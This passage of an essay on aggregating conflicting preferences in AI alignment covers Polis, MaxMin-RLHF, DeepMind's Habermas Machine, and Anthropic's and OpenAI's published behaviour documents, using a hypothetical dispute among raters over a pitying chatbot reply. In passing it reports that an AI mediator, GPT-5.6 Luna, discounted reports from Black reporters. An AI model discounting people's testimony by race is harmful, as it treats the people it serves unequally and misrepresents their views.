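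Connor doubts that the results should be called consensus. The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his group gave up Polis after one trial because the statements it identified had no substantive connection to one another. Connor argues that people form opinions in relation to others, so votes on isolated statements are a poor substitute for discussion. The ban on replies particularly handicaps the ten, who could need more than 140 characters and a chance to answer the obvious objection to explain why the compliment is demeaning.

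*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes a slate of k statements for n people, instead of one statement for everybody. After each statement, the method marks the n/k people who support it most as satisfied and uses the next statement to represent the others. With a hundred raters and ten statements, each statement needs ten supporters, so the ten disabled raters would be just numerous enough to get one of their own. Their share is still proportional to their numbers, but their view doesn't disappear into an average. The method suits a company that is collecting principles to consider, and is less useful when the chatbot must choose a single reply.

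### Training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts people's comparisons of responses into groups with similar preferences and fits a separate reward model to each group, instead of one to everybody's comparisons. It then trains the chatbot to make the lowest group score as high as possible.

Suppose the ninety give the pitying reply a score of 1 and the plain reply 0, while the ten do the opposite. If the chatbot sends the pitying reply with probability p, the average scores are p for the ninety and 1 − p for the ten. Ignoring the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, training looks for

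the p that maximizes min(p, 1 − p)

The answer is one half. The formula doesn't include group sizes, so one objector in a thousand would have the same influence as ten in a hundred, provided the method recognized that person as a separate group.

MaxMin-RLHF strongly protects groups against being outvoted, but it doesn't weight people by what they have at stake. Suppose the plain reply leaves everyone at 0, while the pitying reply gives each of the ninety 20 units of satisfaction and takes 1 unit from each of the ten. A model trained with MaxMin-RLHF would never send the pitying reply, because any use of it lowers the worst-off group's score. Weighting votes by stakes would favour the pitying reply by 1,800 votes to 10.

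Deciding which group is worst served also raises a technical problem, because comparisons between replies reveal only differences in score. If a developer adds 5 to the ninety's scores for both replies, the new scores fit the ninety's choices just as well, but the ten now have the lowest score whatever the chatbot does, and training will give them everything they want. Subtracting 5 does the reverse. To make the method fair, the developer has to choose a common zero point, such as the reply that each group likes least, and that choice requires a judgment about how to compare people's satisfaction.

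Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method raised success rates for minority groups by more than 33% without making the majority worse off. In one experiment, the larger group wanted positive film reviews and the smaller group wanted short ones. The smaller group was outnumbered but not oppressed. The method would also protect slaveholders, or anyone else whose preferences were unusual enough to form a group, so a company would need another basis for deciding which groups deserve this protection.

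### The Habermas Machine

In 2022, a team at Google DeepMind explored a similar idea for a system that writes statements people can agree on. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, recall that the team tested rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissenting participant. Such rules assume that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and people can exploit them by exaggerating. The team's next system, the Habermas Machine, used rankings instead.

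*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that drafts group statements. The 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom, were placed in groups of about five and privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many statements for each group. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system held a simulated election in which every predicted ballot counted equally. Participants then ranked the best drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked revised versions.

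To measure the minority's influence, the researchers converted the opinions and group statements into numbers and placed them on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then looked for the weight w that best fitted

position of statement = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, where each minority member therefore counted about 1.4 times as much as each majority member.

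Nobody had assigned the minority this extra weight. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement appealed to the majority, which prompted the minority to criticize it, and that the revision responded to the criticism. People gained influence by objecting, whatever their social position or expertise. How much each person had at stake also made no difference in the machine's simulated election. Spang and Coeckelbergh objected to that in *A fair Habermas machine should account for unequal stakes*.

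Opinion, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the set of participants, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can therefore give dissenters more than their share of the text while the group as a whole moves away from them. The majority may have had better arguments, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that anyone ignored the minority. If the hundred raters had gone through the process, the final statement might have mentioned the ten's complaint at length, and more people might have ended up thinking that the reply was kind.

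The weight of 0.36 is also an average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the finding about minority influence holds only on average across the experiments, so it doesn't guarantee influence to any particular minority. The average would also be 0.36 if half of the minorities had a weight of 0.60 and the other half 0.12.

A minority also has to be present to object. If the company divided its hundred raters at random into groups of five, about 58% of groups would have no disabled member. Involving more people could make this problem worse. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a thousand people could find common ground first at tables of ten, then within clusters of tables, then between clusters. If the ten disabled raters sat at ten different tables, each table's statement might mention their objection only faintly, and no table would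 argue for it in the next round. If they sat together, one table in ten would state the objection in full.

The predicted ballots are another weak point. The essay warns that the model may misjudge people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to express their views, so the simulated election would misrepresent them even though it counted everyone equally. The essay proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them. A mediator that knew who wrote each opinion could also discount some people's opinions outright, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with reports from Black reporters.

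Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, suggest that participants may have seen the machine as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. If so, some of the agreement it produced might disappear once people learned how it worked. This matters most to those who lose, since they have the strongest reason to ask whether another voting rule would have helped them. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy that the designers built into the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on these and other criticisms to argue that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system used what they wrote.

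Later experiments have tried to help minorities speak within a group. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, describes a system by Lee and colleagues that lets a dissenter confide in a chatbot, which then presents the opinion to the group as its own. This could help a disabled rater who keeps quiet because she expects to be called oversensitive, because listeners can't hold her identity against her. But they also can't take her experience into account or ask her how often such things happen. The review also reports that a chatbot that played devil's advocate against the majority had little effect on how well groups used AI advice.

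### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, so a company facing a dispute like the one over pity could consult a written policy as well as its raters.

Anthropic used to train its models on a list of simple principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 the company was moving towards explaining to the model why it should act in certain ways. The new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the constitution's aim as instilling the values that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Anthropic has not made the public process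 of 2023 its way of deciding what those values are.

The January 2026 constitution lists the protection of vulnerable groups and the equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the things Claude should weigh in deciding what to do. Under it, Claude should also favour conduct that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and take seriously the perspective of those who would object. It assigns no numerical weight to anyone's judgment. Protecting a group is also different from believing what its members say. The chatbot in the hundred-rater case, for example, could pity the wheelchair user because its makers had told it to care for vulnerable people.

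The instruction to take objectors seriously comes closer to helping the ten, but it applies to all objectors, including religious conservatives who dislike what a chatbot tells a gay teenager. The constitution leaves Claude to weigh such objections case by case, which avoids a fixed ranking of groups but makes it hard for the ten to find out how much their testimony counted.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instruct models to describe the significant views on a contested question and give each attention in proportion to the evidence for it. On moral questions, models should usually set out the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but they should say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Neither rule gives extra weight to the views of the people a question concerns. The rule about evidence could still favour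 the ten if they had better evidence about the effects of pity, since it doesn't tell models to weigh views by how many people hold them.

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in asking the public about its current guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their answers with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't. OpenAI says it is investing in such feedback to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how AI behaves. The company still decides which disagreements lead to changes, and broad agreement can hide a small group's objections.

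An earlier OpenAI programme, Democratic Inputs, paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. For example, a disability organization that ran its own inquiry into chatbots could choose the questions as well as answer them.
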